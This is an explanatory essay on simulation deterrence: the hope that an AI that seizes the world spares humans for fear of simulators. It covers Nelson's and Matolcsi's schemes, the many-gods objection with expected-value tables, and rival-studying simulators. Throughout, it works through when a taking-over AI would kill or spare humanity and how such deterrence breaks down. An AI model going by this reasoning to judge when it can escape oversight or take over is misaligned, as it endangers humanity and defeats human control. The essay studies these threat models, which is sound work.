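# Competing simulators, the many-gods objection and acausal extortion

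## Why a misaligned AI might spare humans to please simulators

Simulation deterrence is the hope that an AI that has seized control of the world would spare humans because it might be in a computer simulation, run by simulators who might reward it for mercy or shut it down for killing. People who worry about the long-term risks of AI have discussed the idea since 2007, mostly on mailing lists and forums, and it also appears in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Critics answer that an AI cannot ask its simulators what they want, and that some of them may want humans harmed or may not care. This is called the many-gods objection, after an old reply to Pascal's wager that other gods may punish the faith the wager recommends. If an agent can change its conduct for the sake of someone who never contacts it, that person could also make threats as easily as offers. Writers on the subject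 call such threats acausal extortion.

A misaligned AI has goals that differ from what its makers or humanity want. The stock example is the paperclip maximizer, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It could kill people without malice, because their planet is made of matter it could use and they might try to switch it off. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would do this. Adler, in his review of the book, summarizes their argument as being that a superintelligence will kill everyone because it will have both a reason and the power to do so. He adds that they are writing about machines that nobody has built yet.

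Advocates of simulation deterrence grant most of this. They argue that even an AI with the power and a reason to kill humans might hold back, because it may be unable to tell whether it lives in base reality, the world that nobody is simulating. In the standard argument for this doubt, *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) argued that at least one of three things is true: humanity will very probably die out before it reaches a "posthuman" stage of technology, posthuman civilizations almost never run many simulations of their own history, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. The first two remain open, so the argument does not establish the third. Harris reports in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that Bostrom has defended a probability of around 20 percent for the third possibility.

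An AI about to take over has a further reason to suspect that it is in a simulation. That moment would be the turning point of its planet's history, and whoever won might well want to simulate it many times.

### From a mailing list to *Superintelligence*

In 2004, the philosopher Adam Elga described a deterrent of this kind aimed at a human. In his thought experiment, Dr. Evil learns that someone has made a duplicate of him and will torture it unless it surrenders. The duplicate has the same thoughts as Dr. Evil, and its surroundings look the same as his, so he cannot be sure which of the two he is. Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with his own conclusion that a rational Dr. Evil should let himself be deterred.

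Rolf Nelson made a similar proposal for AI in 2007, in a message to the SL4 mailing list. He described two possible futures. In one, people invent a friendly AI in 2040. In the other, they accidentally release a rogue AI whose only goal is to compute some quantity, C, to 400 decimal places, and which is about to turn the whole Earth into computing hardware to do so. Nelson publicly promised that if the friendly AI arrived, he would ask it to build a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed, with the same goals, beliefs and observations, and to run the copy until it believed it was about to destroy mankind. If the copy went ahead, he would shut it down before it finished computing C. If it relented and rewrote itself to be friendly, he would let it finish.

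Nelson aimed the promise at the other future, in which a rogue AI in the real 2040 would have absorbed the internet, including his message, and could not know whether it was the original or the copy. He also made a more general promise, in case the first was badly chosen. He would ask the friendly AI which promise would have worked best in 2007, and then act as though he had made that one. On his blog he capped the resources this could use at about 1/100,000 of what humanity would have after superintelligence arrived.

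*Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) argues that the weak point of Nelson's proposal is his personal role in it. The rogue AI might not believe that Nelson would have a friendly AI to use, that a friendly AI could model it well enough, or that anyone would ever build one. Turchin addresses the AI directly and collects around 40 arguments, most of them in the style of Pascal's wager, that an AI with almost any goal would do well to keep humans alive, using perhaps a millionth of its resources. One of the possibilities he wants it to consider is that a friendly AI tests rogue ones in simulations.

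Nelson also chose an AI that is easy to reward, because a calculation it carries out inside a simulation is still a real calculation. The simulators can keep their side of the bargain by letting the program run. A paperclip maximizer, however, may see no value in simulated paperclips. It could reason that nothing it does matters if it is in a simulation, so it may as well take the Earth in case it is in base reality. To influence an AI like that, simulators would have to reward it in their own world.

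In 2007 Nelson thought the plan had a small chance of success but was worth pursuing given the stakes. *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (Nelson, 2012) gives a fuller list of ways it could fail. Humans who came through safely might lose interest in keeping the promise, or keep it only in some trivial way. They might have ethical rules against creating minds for this purpose. An AI might treat the arrangement as coercion and ignore it on principle. And if the AI valued every part of the cosmos equally, even a small change to its plans might lose it more than humans were willing to give in return.

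An AI that thinks it might be in a simulation may try to behave in ways its simulators will reward. Bostrom gave this idea its usual name, anthropic capture, after "anthropic" reasoning, which is reasoning about which observer one happens to be. *Superintelligence* classes it as a form of capability control, the methods that restrain an AI without giving it better goals. John Danaher, summarizing the chapter in 2014 for IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, describes a similar proposal in which a small doubt may be enough to restrain an AI. The designers make the AI desire secret reward tokens, with the first token worth 99 percent of all the satisfaction it could ever have, the second worth 99 percent of the remainder, and so on. If the AI thinks disobedience carries at least a 2 percent risk of losing the next token, and obedience less than 1 percent, it obeys. Anthropic capture relies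 on the same kind of fear, but simulators control the reward instead of the people who hold the tokens. Danaher reports that Bostrom also listed an AI's thoughts about being simulated among the reasons the token scheme might fail, so this doubt could interfere with a restraint as well as supply one.

### Trade without contact

How much any of this can influence an AI depends partly on how it makes decisions. Suppose two people who know each other's way of thinking very well are in separate sealed rooms and cannot communicate. Each has a button that costs them $1 to press and gives the other person $10.

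Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects. Pressing does not affect whether the other person presses, so a causal reasoner keeps the dollar. Evidential decision theory recommends the act an agent would be happiest to learn she had chosen. If the two people reason alike, pressing is strong evidence that the other person presses too, so an evidential reasoner presses and expects to end $9 ahead. Under updateless decision theory, an agent follows the policy she would have chosen before learning which situation she is in. Before knowing which room would be hers, she would want both buttons pressed, so she presses.

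If each person presses because she predicts that the other will, they have made an acausal trade. The term covers any exchange between agents that cannot communicate, in which each acts on its prediction of what the other does.

Simulation deterrence works like a trade between a human civilization in a future where alignment succeeded and an AI in a future where it failed. The two can never meet. The AI spares the Earth in its world, and the humans hand over some planets in theirs. Both can gain because many people care far more about the survival of everyone alive than about the last few planets out of billions, while a paperclip maximizer cares about how many planets it gets.

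A causal reasoner could accept this deal. Simulators watch what a simulated AI does and reward it accordingly, so an AI that takes seriously the chance of being simulated can cause its own reward in the ordinary way. But if the AI becomes convinced that it is in base reality, good behavior no longer brings a reward. A causal reasoner would then take the Earth, while an updateless one would keep to the policy it would have chosen before it knew. For the scheme to work on both, the AI must commit to good behavior while it is still unsure whether it is simulated.

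### Matolcsi's scheme

David Matolcsi published the fullest version of the plan in September 2024, in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. He was replying to Soares, who had argued that decision theory would not save humanity and that nobody could talk a superintelligence into submission with clever simulation arguments. Matolcsi had heard pieces of his argument from various people and did not claim it was new, but he was frustrated that he could not find it written up.

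Matolcsi first imagines that humanity builds an aligned superintelligence, spreads over a large part of the universe, and devotes a small fraction of its resources to simulating societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations only have to fool a young AI that is just clever enough to take over its world and hasn't had time to build far cleverer successors. He thinks computer simulations will be good enough. If they are not, the future humans could set aside physical planets, let life evolve there until it builds AI, and keep watch with tiny robots.

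In some of these worlds, a misaligned AI takes over and the simulators observe what it does. To win their approval, the AI must first make the world stable and prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI, while otherwise leaving humans unharmed. It must then alter its own code so that it can never harm them, and let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, interfering only as needed to keep them from destroying themselves with some new technology. It must do all this before it becomes intelligent or well informed enough to expect to find out whether it is in a simulation, and it fails if it tries to find out first.

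If the AI complies, the simulators have their own superintelligent advisers check that the commitment will bind both the AI and its successors. The simulators then reveal themselves and give the AI 10 planets in the real universe to use as it likes, subject to constraints such as a ban on torturing sentient beings. If the AI does not comply, the simulators stop it, and it gets at most a server to run on.

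Matolcsi sketches how the reward would depend on the AI's conduct. He would deduct from the 10 planets in proportion to the number of people the AI killed in taking over, but would still give it 2 if it permanently left some humans alive and free. It could earn another 10 by improving the Earth, provided that he approved of the changes and the people living there did not really object. The AI would have to predict what its simulators reward, though it would not need to know the exact terms. Matolcsi compares this to how AIs in training already learn to predict which answers humans will approve.

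The scheme is meant for a world in which alignment fails and nobody is simulating anything. The AI that takes over has the same evidence as its simulated counterparts, so if the argument persuades them, it also persuades this AI, which rewrites itself to leave humans alone. It then sets off to conquer the universe. As centuries pass and no simulator appears, it becomes more confident that it is in base reality, since few simulators would bother to run a world so large. But by then the rule against harming humans is part of its code, so it leaves them the Earth and takes the rest of the universe.

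Matolcsi acknowledges that this is a modest prize. He regards the loss of the rest of the universe as a huge tragedy, and concedes that the scheme would do little to prevent killing during the takeover itself, when an AI rushing to beat its rivals might use weapons of mass destruction and accept a smaller reward. He is arguing against the confident prediction that AI would kill literally everyone.

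The humans who win would also have to want to give planets away. A total utilitarian, who adds up all the good in the world, would see giving away ten planets in one future to save one in another as a net loss. Matolcsi makes the offer out of a more ordinary moral feeling, that he does not want his friends and their children killed. He thinks a small group of people who share that feeling could provide enough planets without the utilitarians.

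### The sum

Suppose the AI values each planet equally, as a paperclip maximizer would, and has a credence of 2/3 that it is in one of Matolcsi's simulations and 1/3 that it is in base reality.

| Where the AI is | Credence | Planets gained by sparing humans | Planets lost by sparing humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation that rewards sparing | 2/3 | 10 | 0 |
| Base reality | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

By sparing humans, the AI then gains 2/3 × 10, or about 6.7, planets in expectation and loses 1/3 × 1, or about 0.33. With a credence of *p* in such a simulation, it would still come out ahead whenever 10*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, meaning any *p* above 1/11, or about 9 percent.

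An updateless AI could reach the same answer without estimating whether it is in a simulation. Suppose it gives equal weight to two possible worlds, one in which humans won and ran two simulated takeovers, and one in which the AI won and the only takeover was real. A policy of sparing humans gains 20 planets in the first world and gives up 1 in the second, which is again a ratio of 20 to 1.

The credence of 2/3 is only an illustration, and the winners can influence it by choosing how many simulations to run, at least if an AI should judge its chances by counting them. If civilizations like ours solved alignment once in a thousand tries, each success would need about 2,000 simulated takeovers to bring the credence up to 2/3. Giving every one of those AIs its full reward would take about 20,000 planets, which is very little for a civilization that spans galaxies. But the number of planets needed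 grows as the odds of success shrink. Soares suggested that the outcome may be nearly settled already, and that if humanity could win only by having 75 even-odds quantum events all go its way, its survivors could hardly secure a single star for the losers with everything they owned. The chance of 75 such events all going humanity's way is about one in 4 × 10²². Matolcsi doubts that the odds are nearly that bad, and sees no reason to measure them from today, because a civilization that started from where ours was 200 years ago and did better could run the simulations just as well.

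Sparing the Earth may also mean giving up more than one planet. The quickest way into space might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory, which would make it uninhabitable, so keeping people alive could delay the AI's expansion. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that each year of delay puts three more galaxies out of reach forever, because the universe is expanding. Three galaxies are far more than ten planets, but they are only about one part in 5 billion of what is reachable. Allowing for alien civilizations that might claim territory first, Matolcsi puts the loss from a year's delay at no more than one part in a hundred million. He thinks enough people care about their friends and families to contribute one part in ten million. The AI would again be offered ten times what it gave up, so the calculation would give the same result as before.

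The whole argument depends on the table's entry of 10 planets for sparing humans, and larger rewards or more simulations do not help establish that entry. To fill it in, the AI has to know what its simulators reward, which it could not learn merely from being in a simulation. Soares had already written that he saw no particular reason to expect simulators to give a paperclip maximizer extra resources for being nice to humans. Matolcsi thinks that a successful humanity would stand out among the possible simulators, and he published his proposal partly so that a future AI would find it and have evidence of what such people would want. But he lists "too many possible simulators" with too many different goals among the ways his hope could fail. Nelson described a similar problem in 2012, writing that other simulation arguments might completely outweigh his own in the AI's calculations, and that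 it would then be hard for anyone to predict or influence what the AI did.

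## The many-gods objection

The many-gods objection began as a reply to Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, who argued in his unfinished notes that believing in God is the best bet a person can make. As Alan Hájek explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, Pascal thought that reason could not settle whether God exists, and he offered practical grounds for belief, rather than a proof, to people who had to live either as believers or as nonbelievers.

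### Pascal's bet

The wager compares two choices in two possible worlds.

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Believe | Infinite reward | Some finite value |
| Do not believe | Some finite value | Some finite value |

The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Any fraction of an infinite reward is still infinite, so believing has infinite expected value as long as the probability that God exists is above zero, while not believing has only finite expected value. Someone who accepts the table and wants the highest expected value should therefore believe, even if she thinks the probability that God exists is one in a billion.

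The best-known objection to this argument is that the table has too few columns. Pascal had the Catholic God in mind, so the column for "God does not exist" covers both a world with no god and worlds with other gods, who may save only their own followers. Denis Diderot made the point in 1746: "An Imam could reason just as well this way." J. L. Mackie later wrote that the one true church might be that of the Anabaptists, the Mormons, the Sunni Muslims or the worshippers of Kali or Odin. James Cargile showed how easy it is to invent more candidates by suggesting that we imagine, for every real number, a god who prefers contemplating that number to doing anything else.

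A rival god is a problem for the wager only if its reward is big enough to compete and its demands conflict with those of the other gods. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*, Hájek notes that if all the gods were content with a shared belief, a person could adopt it without knowing God's favorite number. The hardest rival to accommodate is what Michael Martin called the "perverse master", who punishes people who wager for him and rewards those who don't.

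### Comparing the gods' chances

Pascal's defenders mostly answer that some gods are more probable than others. George Schlesinger proposed that if several bets all have infinite expected value, a person should choose the one most likely to win. Jeff Jordan dismisses the outlandish gods because they have "no backing of tradition". William Lycan and Schlesinger appeal to simplicity, as scientists do when several theories fit the same data. They think a perfect God is the simplest kind, since perfection implies all the other traditional attributes, whereas a god with peculiar tastes needs extra explanation. Paul Bartha treats the wager as a series of decisions. In each round, a person raises or lowers the probability of each god according to how good a bet that god seemed in the previous round. Bartha accepts only probabilities that stay stable under this process, and shows that some do, which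 gives Pascal a partial defense.

Craig Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* (2018), explains why the probabilities have to matter. He imagines drawing a marble from an urn that holds one white marble and 999,999 black ones. One lottery ticket wins if the marble is black, and another wins if it is white. Anyone would choose the first ticket. But if the prize is infinite, both tickets have infinite expected value, so comparing expected values gives no reason to prefer either. Duncan finds this absurd, so he gives salvation a finite value, *H*, which can be as large as the argument needs.

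He then compares a god who saves only Christians with one who saves only skeptics. Let *p*C and *p*S be their probabilities, and let *k* stand for everything that belief costs or gains a person in this life. Becoming a Christian is the better bet when

*p*C − *p*S > *k* / *H*

Since *H* is enormous, the right-hand side is almost zero. Belief is the better choice if the Christian-favoring god is even slightly more probable than the skeptic-favoring one. A critic therefore has to do more than say that a skeptic-favoring god is possible.

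Duncan still thinks a more modest form of the objection succeeds, because nobody can tell which of the two gods is more probable. He considers the New Testament very weak evidence for the first. But he finds it hard to believe that a good god would provide too little evidence and then save only the people who believed anyway. A god who rewarded people for respecting the lack of evidence would be a little less unjust. Duncan puts both probabilities at a small fraction of one percent and doubts that human judgment can distinguish numbers so small, so the wager gives no guidance. A reader who finds the scriptures stronger evidence than he does could reject this conclusion, because the modest objection depends on how the evidence for the two gods compares.

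### From gods to simulators

With simulators in place of gods, the objection has five premises:

1. A misaligned AI thinks it may be in a simulation whose makers will treat it differently depending on what it does to humans.
2. It cannot ask them what they want.
3. The possible simulators want incompatible things. Friendly simulators reward sparing humans, hostile simulators reward harming them, and indifferent simulators reward neither.
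4. The AI has no good reason to think that friendly simulators are more probable than hostile ones, or probable enough to be worth pleasing.
5. The AI does whatever has the highest expected value.

If the objection is right, the possibility of simulators gives the AI no clear reason to spare anyone, so it does what it would have done anyway.

Advocates of simulation deterrence rely on the first premise in their own argument, and their calculations assume the fifth. They can weaken the second by publishing promises for the AI to read, as Nelson and Matolcsi did. But the AI cannot learn from one group's promise what other would-be simulators want. The third premise is true only if pleasing one simulator means displeasing another. Most of the dispute is about the fourth.

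The many-gods objection can succeed more easily here than against Pascal, whose reader has no reason to go either way if the gods cancel out. The AI still wants the matter that the Earth is made of even if the simulators cancel out, so it would kill everyone to get it.

In another respect the objection is harder to make, because a simulator needs computers and a reason to use them for this purpose, while a god only has to be conceivable. Anyone who proposes a simulator with a favorite real number has to explain why it would simulate a planet that is about to build advanced AI. There are therefore fewer plausible simulators than conceivable gods, and the AI may know something about which simulators are plausible.

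### The formula and three cases

Let *p*ᵢ be the probability the AI assigns to being in a simulation run by simulators of type *i*. Let *r*ᵢ be what those simulators would give it for sparing humans, minus what they would give it for harming them. This is positive for friendly simulators, zero for indifferent ones and negative for hostile ones. Let *b* be the probability of base reality and *c* the cost of sparing humans there. The AI should spare humans when

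Σ *p*ᵢ*r*ᵢ > *b* × *c*

The left-hand side sums probability times reward over all types of simulator. The right-hand side includes only base reality because a paperclip maximizer does not value simulated planets. An AI that did value them would also have to count what it gave up inside each simulation.

In all three cases below, the probability of being in base reality is 40 percent, sparing humans means giving up 1 planet, and simulators who offer a reward offer 10 planets.

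| Friendly | Hostile | Indifferent | Expected reward for sparing | Expected cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 0% | 6 | 0.4 | Spare humans |
| 1% | 0% | 59% | 0.1 | 0.4 | Take the Earth |
| 15% | 5% | 40% | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.4 | Spare humans |

In the first case, every simulator is friendly, and the AI has a strong reason to show mercy. In the second, nearly all are indifferent, and the reward is too small. The friendly simulators could still change the AI's mind by offering more than 40 planets, since 1 percent of 40 is 0.4. If their share fell to a tenth of a percent, they would need to offer more than 400. Indifferent simulators increase the reward that friendly ones must offer for mercy, but they never give the AI a reason to harm anyone.

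They raise it only when the AI shifts probability from friendly simulators to indifferent ones. Suppose the AI in the first case learns of a huge number of indifferent simulations and now thinks it has a 99 percent chance of being in one. If its other probabilities shrink in proportion, it has a 0.6 percent chance of being in a friendly simulation and a 0.4 percent chance of being in base reality. The expected reward is 0.06 and the expected cost is 0.004, so the ratio is 15 to 1, the same as before. Friendly simulations are now rare among simulations, but this doesn't matter because the AI only needs to compare them with base reality.

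Hostile simulators do more damage because, in the third case, each percentage point of probability for them cancels a point for friendly ones. If the hostile share rose from 5 percent to more than 11 percent, at the expense of the indifferent share, the AI would take the Earth even though friendly simulators were still more probable. Above 15 percent, the expected reward for sparing humans would be negative, so the AI would have a reason to harm them even if leaving them alone cost nothing. Larger rewards from friendly simulators would not help if hostile ones matched every increase. With 5 percent friendly and 15 percent hostile, the expected reward is −1 planet if the rewards are 10 planets and −2 if they are 20. Encouraging an AI to think about its simulators is therefore risky, because in a case like this it would have been better to say nothing.

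Another worry about the formula is that base reality might be so valuable that even a small chance of being there should decide how to act. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, by Matolcsi, considers a similar argument about human choices. If people are in a simulation, they can hope for a server and perhaps a few planets, but in base reality they could have the whole universe, so they should act as though they are in base reality. Matolcsi is amused that this reverses Pascal's wager, since a god almost certainly exists but far more is at stake if there isn't one. He isn't convinced, partly because the simulators' universe might be vastly larger than ours. In any case, the argument would have little effect on an AI's choice to spare humans, because the right-hand side of the formula includes only what the AI gives up by sparing them. In these examples that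 is one planet, and the AI can still take the rest of the universe.

### "No particular reason"

The fourth premise appears in Soares's *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, which Matolcsi was answering. Soares grants an imaginary opponent that people are in a simulation to some small degree, but sees "no particular reason" to expect the simulators to reward a paperclip maximizer for kindness. They might as well reward the AI for achieving its own goals very well, or for filling the universe with molecular corkscrews. He doesn't think an AI should take those possibilities seriously either. He mentions them because he thinks people came up with merciful simulators because they wanted things to turn out well.

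Both simulators in his examples are close to indifferent about whether the AI spares the Earth, rather than hostile. An AI could please a corkscrew enthusiast by making corkscrews out of the rest of the universe, so that demand barely conflicts with the demand to spare the Earth. A simulator who rewarded the AI for achieving its own goals would reduce the reward only slightly for sparing the Earth, which is one planet out of billions.

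His argument is more damaging as a challenge to the probability in the table's first column. If there is no particular reason to expect friendly simulators, an AI might give them a probability of 1 percent, as in the second case, or far less. An advocate has to explain why they deserve more than a very small probability. Soares separately doubts that simulators who cared about humans could offer more than those who wanted something else, but that objection concerns the size of the offer.

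### The "Alignment by default" exchange

*Alignment by default*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and AI, tries to show that even a tiny probability of being in a simulation would be enough to make an AI spare humanity. It uses a figure from Yudkowsky, who imagined a superintelligence building a Dyson shell, a structure that surrounds the Sun and captures its light. Leaving a hole so that sunlight could still reach the Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the AI's income, or less than half a billionth. Yudkowsky did not think that such a small loss gave people much reason for hope. The post asks whether the AI wouldn't assign a much higher probability than 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to being in a simulation run to test whether it would spare its creators.

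The poster added that the AI would refuse to lower this probability later. Any AI that reached the real world would find evidence that it was there, so nobody could trust an AI that became dangerous on finding such evidence, and a test for trustworthy AIs would have to fail it. Matolcsi's scheme similarly requires the AI to commit itself before it investigates.

Under the formula, the threshold of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ is correct only if passing the test is worth about as much to the AI as its entire income in base reality. The small amount the AI gives up by sparing humans would not produce such a low threshold by itself. Matolcsi's simulators offer ten times whatever the AI gives up, so his threshold stays at about 9 percent however small that amount is.

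Some replies questioned the cost, *c*. One commenter argued that an AI concerned with such small probabilities should also consider the small chance that the surviving humans would fight back or build a rival AI, or that a slower takeover would expose it to other dangers. Each of these would raise *c*. The poster replied that an AI could let people live without letting them build another AI, and that stopping them would take very few of its resources.

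The longest argument was with a critic who also saw no particular reason for the AI to think that anyone was testing its mercy. The simulators might want to know how efficiently it could use every atom, including those in its creators' bodies. The poster answered that creators would presumably prefer to survive. The critic pointed out that the creators the AI knows are inside the simulation with it, so their preferences don't show what the simulators want. A different AI might be running the simulation to measure the first one's abilities.

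The critic then listed other possible tests, including whether the AI was willing to kill its creators, how well it designed Dyson spheres and how well it pursued its own goals. The poster countered with tests that an AI might pass without killing anyone, such as achieving its goals unnoticed, trading with its creators or doing nothing. The critic replied that an AI could kill everyone unnoticed, or trade with people and kill them afterwards. Human survival is a specific outcome, and most tests would not require it. The critic concluded that humans would be safe only if the simulations that reward actions that let them survive had a higher total probability than those that reward actions that lead to their deaths.

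This usefully corrects the original post. If friendly and hostile simulators both offer a prize as large as the AI's whole income, the formula requires the friendly probability to exceed the hostile one by 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ times *b*. If *b*, the chance of base reality, is 40 percent, that margin is 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. The condition has the same form as Duncan's. Because the AI would give up little for a chance at a huge prize, it can disregard almost any number of indifferent simulators, but its choice then depends almost entirely on whether friendly or hostile ones are more probable.

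The critic's condition is too strict, though, because it counts every test that an AI might pass by killing people as a reason to kill them. Suppose simulators reward an AI for building a Dyson sphere, in proportion to the energy it collects. An AI that leaves a hole for the Earth loses less than a billionth of its reward. Even if it thinks there is a 59 percent chance of such a test, a 1 percent chance of an equally large reward for mercy outweighs the loss tens of millions of times over. The poster's revised argument relied on a similar point. Hardly anyone would run a simulation specifically to encourage the killing of humans, so in most simulations their deaths would be a by-product, and an AI could avoid killing them at very little loss, just in case. The poster suspected that this argument proved too much, but could not see what was wrong with it.

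The argument for disregarding indifferent simulators would fail if the simulators rewarded only the best performer. The AI could then lose the whole prize over a tiny shortfall, and a simulator who cared only about energy would in effect be hostile. The critic described such a contest, in which a more powerful AI runs many copies to find the best way of getting rid of humanity and carries out the winning plan in reality. That simulator would be hostile under any scoring system. The critic was right that someone can make up a plausible story for almost any kind of test, but most of the stories in the exchange are about indifferent simulators, and the AI can disregard those if mercy takes few enough resources and the reward for it is large enough.

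The poster was "approximately completely unsure" what would happen, and considered this good news compared with a 99 percent chance that everyone dies. But being unsure which simulators are more probable does not mean that humans have an even chance. If the AI had no way to compare friendly and hostile simulators and treated them as exactly equal, any disadvantage to sparing humans, however small, would be enough for it to decide against sparing them.

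### Whether salience is evidence

Matolcsi offers a reason to expect friendly simulators. An AI that suspected it was in a simulation would consider who might want to simulate the Earth at the time when such AIs were being built. He thinks the most salient candidate is whoever went on to conquer the universe from there, which could be humans with an aligned AI or an unaligned AI. He believes the humans would have at least as much reason to run the simulation, and probably more. The AI should therefore think its simulators are at least as likely to be friendly as humanity is to win. He accepts that there may be other candidates but doubts that many would be as probable.

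One reply to Matolcsi's post defends the scheme by suggesting that the first AI to take over might not be an ideal reasoner. It might think of human simulators, make concessions to them, and only later consider what anyone else would offer. This could happen even if human simulators are uncommon, but the AI would have to be clever enough to take over the world and thoughtful enough to care about simulators, yet slow to imagine more than one kind. If it learned of Matolcsi's promise from his post, it would also see Soares's objection, which the post quotes.

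Salience is much weaker as a claim about which simulators are probable. James Franklin defended Pascal in a similar way, arguing that the wager was addressed to worldly Parisians around 1660, for whom Catholicism and atheism were the only serious possibilities. Paul Saka answered that those Parisians knew about Judaism, Islam, Protestantism and Greek and Roman paganism, and could easily imagine further religions. Duncan makes a related point against Jordan, who wants to exclude gods that are not a "live option" for the person deciding. Duncan argues that if she has any evidence for such a god, she cannot give it a probability of zero merely because she doesn't take it seriously. A superintelligence would have even less justification than the Parisians for ignoring other possibilities.

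An AI that learned about the world from human writing will find it natural to think of human simulators, whether or not humans run most of the simulations. Its situation may not help it work out who is simulating it, because it would be equally likely to see a planet on the verge of building advanced AI whether humanity's descendants or an unaligned AI were running the simulation.

Matolcsi's appeal to salience, however, rests on an argument about motive. The winners of a struggle for the Earth would have an obvious interest in how it went, which admirers of corkscrews would lack. This is a reason to take human simulators more seriously than an arbitrary alternative, so Soares's "no particular reason" seems too strong. How much this helps depends on estimates of how often humanity wins and how often human simulators would reward mercy.

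Suppose the AI thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it is in a simulation, and that humanity wins one time in five. If human and AI victors run equally many simulations, it has a 12 percent chance of being in one run by humanity's descendants. Those descendants might not plan to reward anyone, because they might be running the simulation to study history or as a game. The critic in the 2024 exchange thought that entertainment could account for most of the detailed simulations that humans would make. If only one in ten of the human-run simulations rewarded mercy with 10 planets, the expected reward would be 0.12 planets. That is less than the expected 0.4 planets the AI would give up by sparing humans, so it would take the Earth. If half of them did, the expected reward would be 0.6 planets and it would spare humans. The break-even point is one third. Below that, the simulators would have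 to offer more than 10 planets, and with one in ten they would have to offer a little over 33.

Matolcsi's published promise is a better reason to raise this estimate than salience is, because it is evidence about what at least one possible simulator wants. He is much less certain what simulators might want from him. He has no clear best guess beyond ordinary morality, and he says he sometimes tries praying in case anyone answers. He can be more confident about what simulators would want from the AI because he knows why he would simulate it himself.

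The example leaves another 48 percent for simulations run by unaligned AIs and treats all of these AIs as indifferent. Matolcsi suspects that unaligned AIs would have less reason than humans to simulate the Earth, but an AI that expected to meet rivals elsewhere in the universe might want to know how such rivals begin.

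## Superintelligences that simulate other civilizations to learn about rivals

In *Our Reality*, Miller and Turchin (2025) argue that people are probably living in a simulation of this kind. They imagine that a paperclip maximizer has taken over thousands of galaxies and is still expanding. It expects to meet other superintelligences that want the same resources, but it doesn't know what they will be like. So it simulates a great many evolved species until each one builds a superintelligence, to see what kind they end up with. Miller and Turchin use "paperclip maximizer" loosely and doubt that the simulator's goal is really paperclips.

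The simulator starts with evolved species because evolution could produce far fewer kinds of mind than there are kinds of possible superintelligence. If it learns what those species tend to build, it can estimate how often it will meet each kind of rival and decide how many resources to devote to defense. It could also avoid wars, or start trading before it meets anyone, because superintelligences that can infer each other's values may not need to exchange messages first.

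Much of Miller and Turchin's evidence consists of coincidences that their idea would explain. If the arrival of superintelligence is the most important event in history, it is strange to be alive just before it, unless most people who seem to live at that time are in simulations of it. Aliens have not contacted us, which makes sense if a species is worth studying only when nobody else controls what it builds. Humans also appeared early in the history of the universe. An AI that arises early has time to occupy more space, so a simulator has more reason to study early civilizations. But simulators like Matolcsi's would explain equally well why we seem to live just before superintelligence.

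### Earlier versions of the idea

Jaan Tallinn's talk *Why Now?* (2012) tells the story of Fred, a programmer who hears that his work may decide the fate of the universe. To explain how anyone could end up in such an unlikely position, Tallinn suggested that superintelligences elsewhere simulate moments like Fred's because they want to talk to each other. Light is slow and never arrives from the most distant regions, so a superintelligence might run a copy of another one and talk to that. If the other did the same with an accurate copy of the first, they would in effect have had a conversation.

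To find another superintelligence worth talking to, a superintelligence would have to search through many possible ones. Tallinn pointed out that it could save effort by simulating any history they share once, instead of repeating it for each of them. It would run history to the end, go back one step and try a different continuation, then go back two steps, and so on. If history has ten forks with two branches each, the program runs the opening stage once and the final stage 1,024 times. About half of all the stages it runs are final ones, so a simulated person should not be surprised to live near the end of history.

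How close most simulated time is to the appearance of a superintelligence depends on the time between forks. If history forked every second, about half of all simulated time would fall in the last second before a superintelligence appeared, but Tallinn's audience in 2012 was more than a decade away from that point. The search explains a date like 2012 only if the forks are years apart.

Yvain (2011) had already imagined rival superintelligences in a short story, later republished on Slate Star Codex as *The Demiurge's Older Brother*. A new superintelligence realizes that another star system may have produced one within the last thousand years. If so, the newer one is doomed as soon as the older one arrives. Without any contact, the two possible rivals agree that whichever turns out to be stronger will protect the other's values, as long as this isn't too inconvenient. They can reach this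 agreement without simulating each other's civilizations.

### The four premises

Miller and Turchin think their conclusion follows for anyone who accepts four claims:

1. Humans are likely to create a paperclip maximizer.
2. Humans are a fairly typical high-tech species, so other species often create paperclip maximizers too.
3. Paperclip maximizers spend significant resources on working out what other superintelligences they will meet.
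4. People are most likely to be in whichever kind of simulation contains the most conscious observers like them.

People who expect alignment to succeed will reject the claim that humans are likely to create a paperclip maximizer, but an aligned superintelligence that spread through space would also expect to meet rivals. One commenter made this point in objecting to the post's insistence on paperclip maximizers, and added that any expanding AI would want an accurate estimate of what it would face. An aligned AI might also reward mercy after its study. Miller and Turchin count the suffering in the world as evidence against kind simulators, and they think there are far fewer kinds of aligned AI than unaligned AI. Still, the need to study rivals does not by itself show that the simulator is unaligned.

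The claim that humans are typical conflicts with another part of the post. Miller and Turchin suggest that the simulator runs few simulations of wise species because those species build relatively few kinds of aligned AI. Reckless species build a wider variety of AIs, so the simulator needs more runs to sample them. Miller and Turchin use this to explain why humans are racing toward disaster. But it would mean that simulated species are more reckless, on average, than real ones. People in such a simulation could not use humanity's behavior to estimate how often real civilizations create paperclip maximizers, which is what the argument requires.

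A commenter described a sampling method with the same effect. Playing millions of random hands is a wasteful way to test a poker program, since the program will fold most of the weak ones every time. The tester learns more by replaying hands that could go either way. A simulator using this method would keep rerunning histories in which small events made a big difference, and the people in them would see an unusually precarious world.

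### Whether the research is worth its cost

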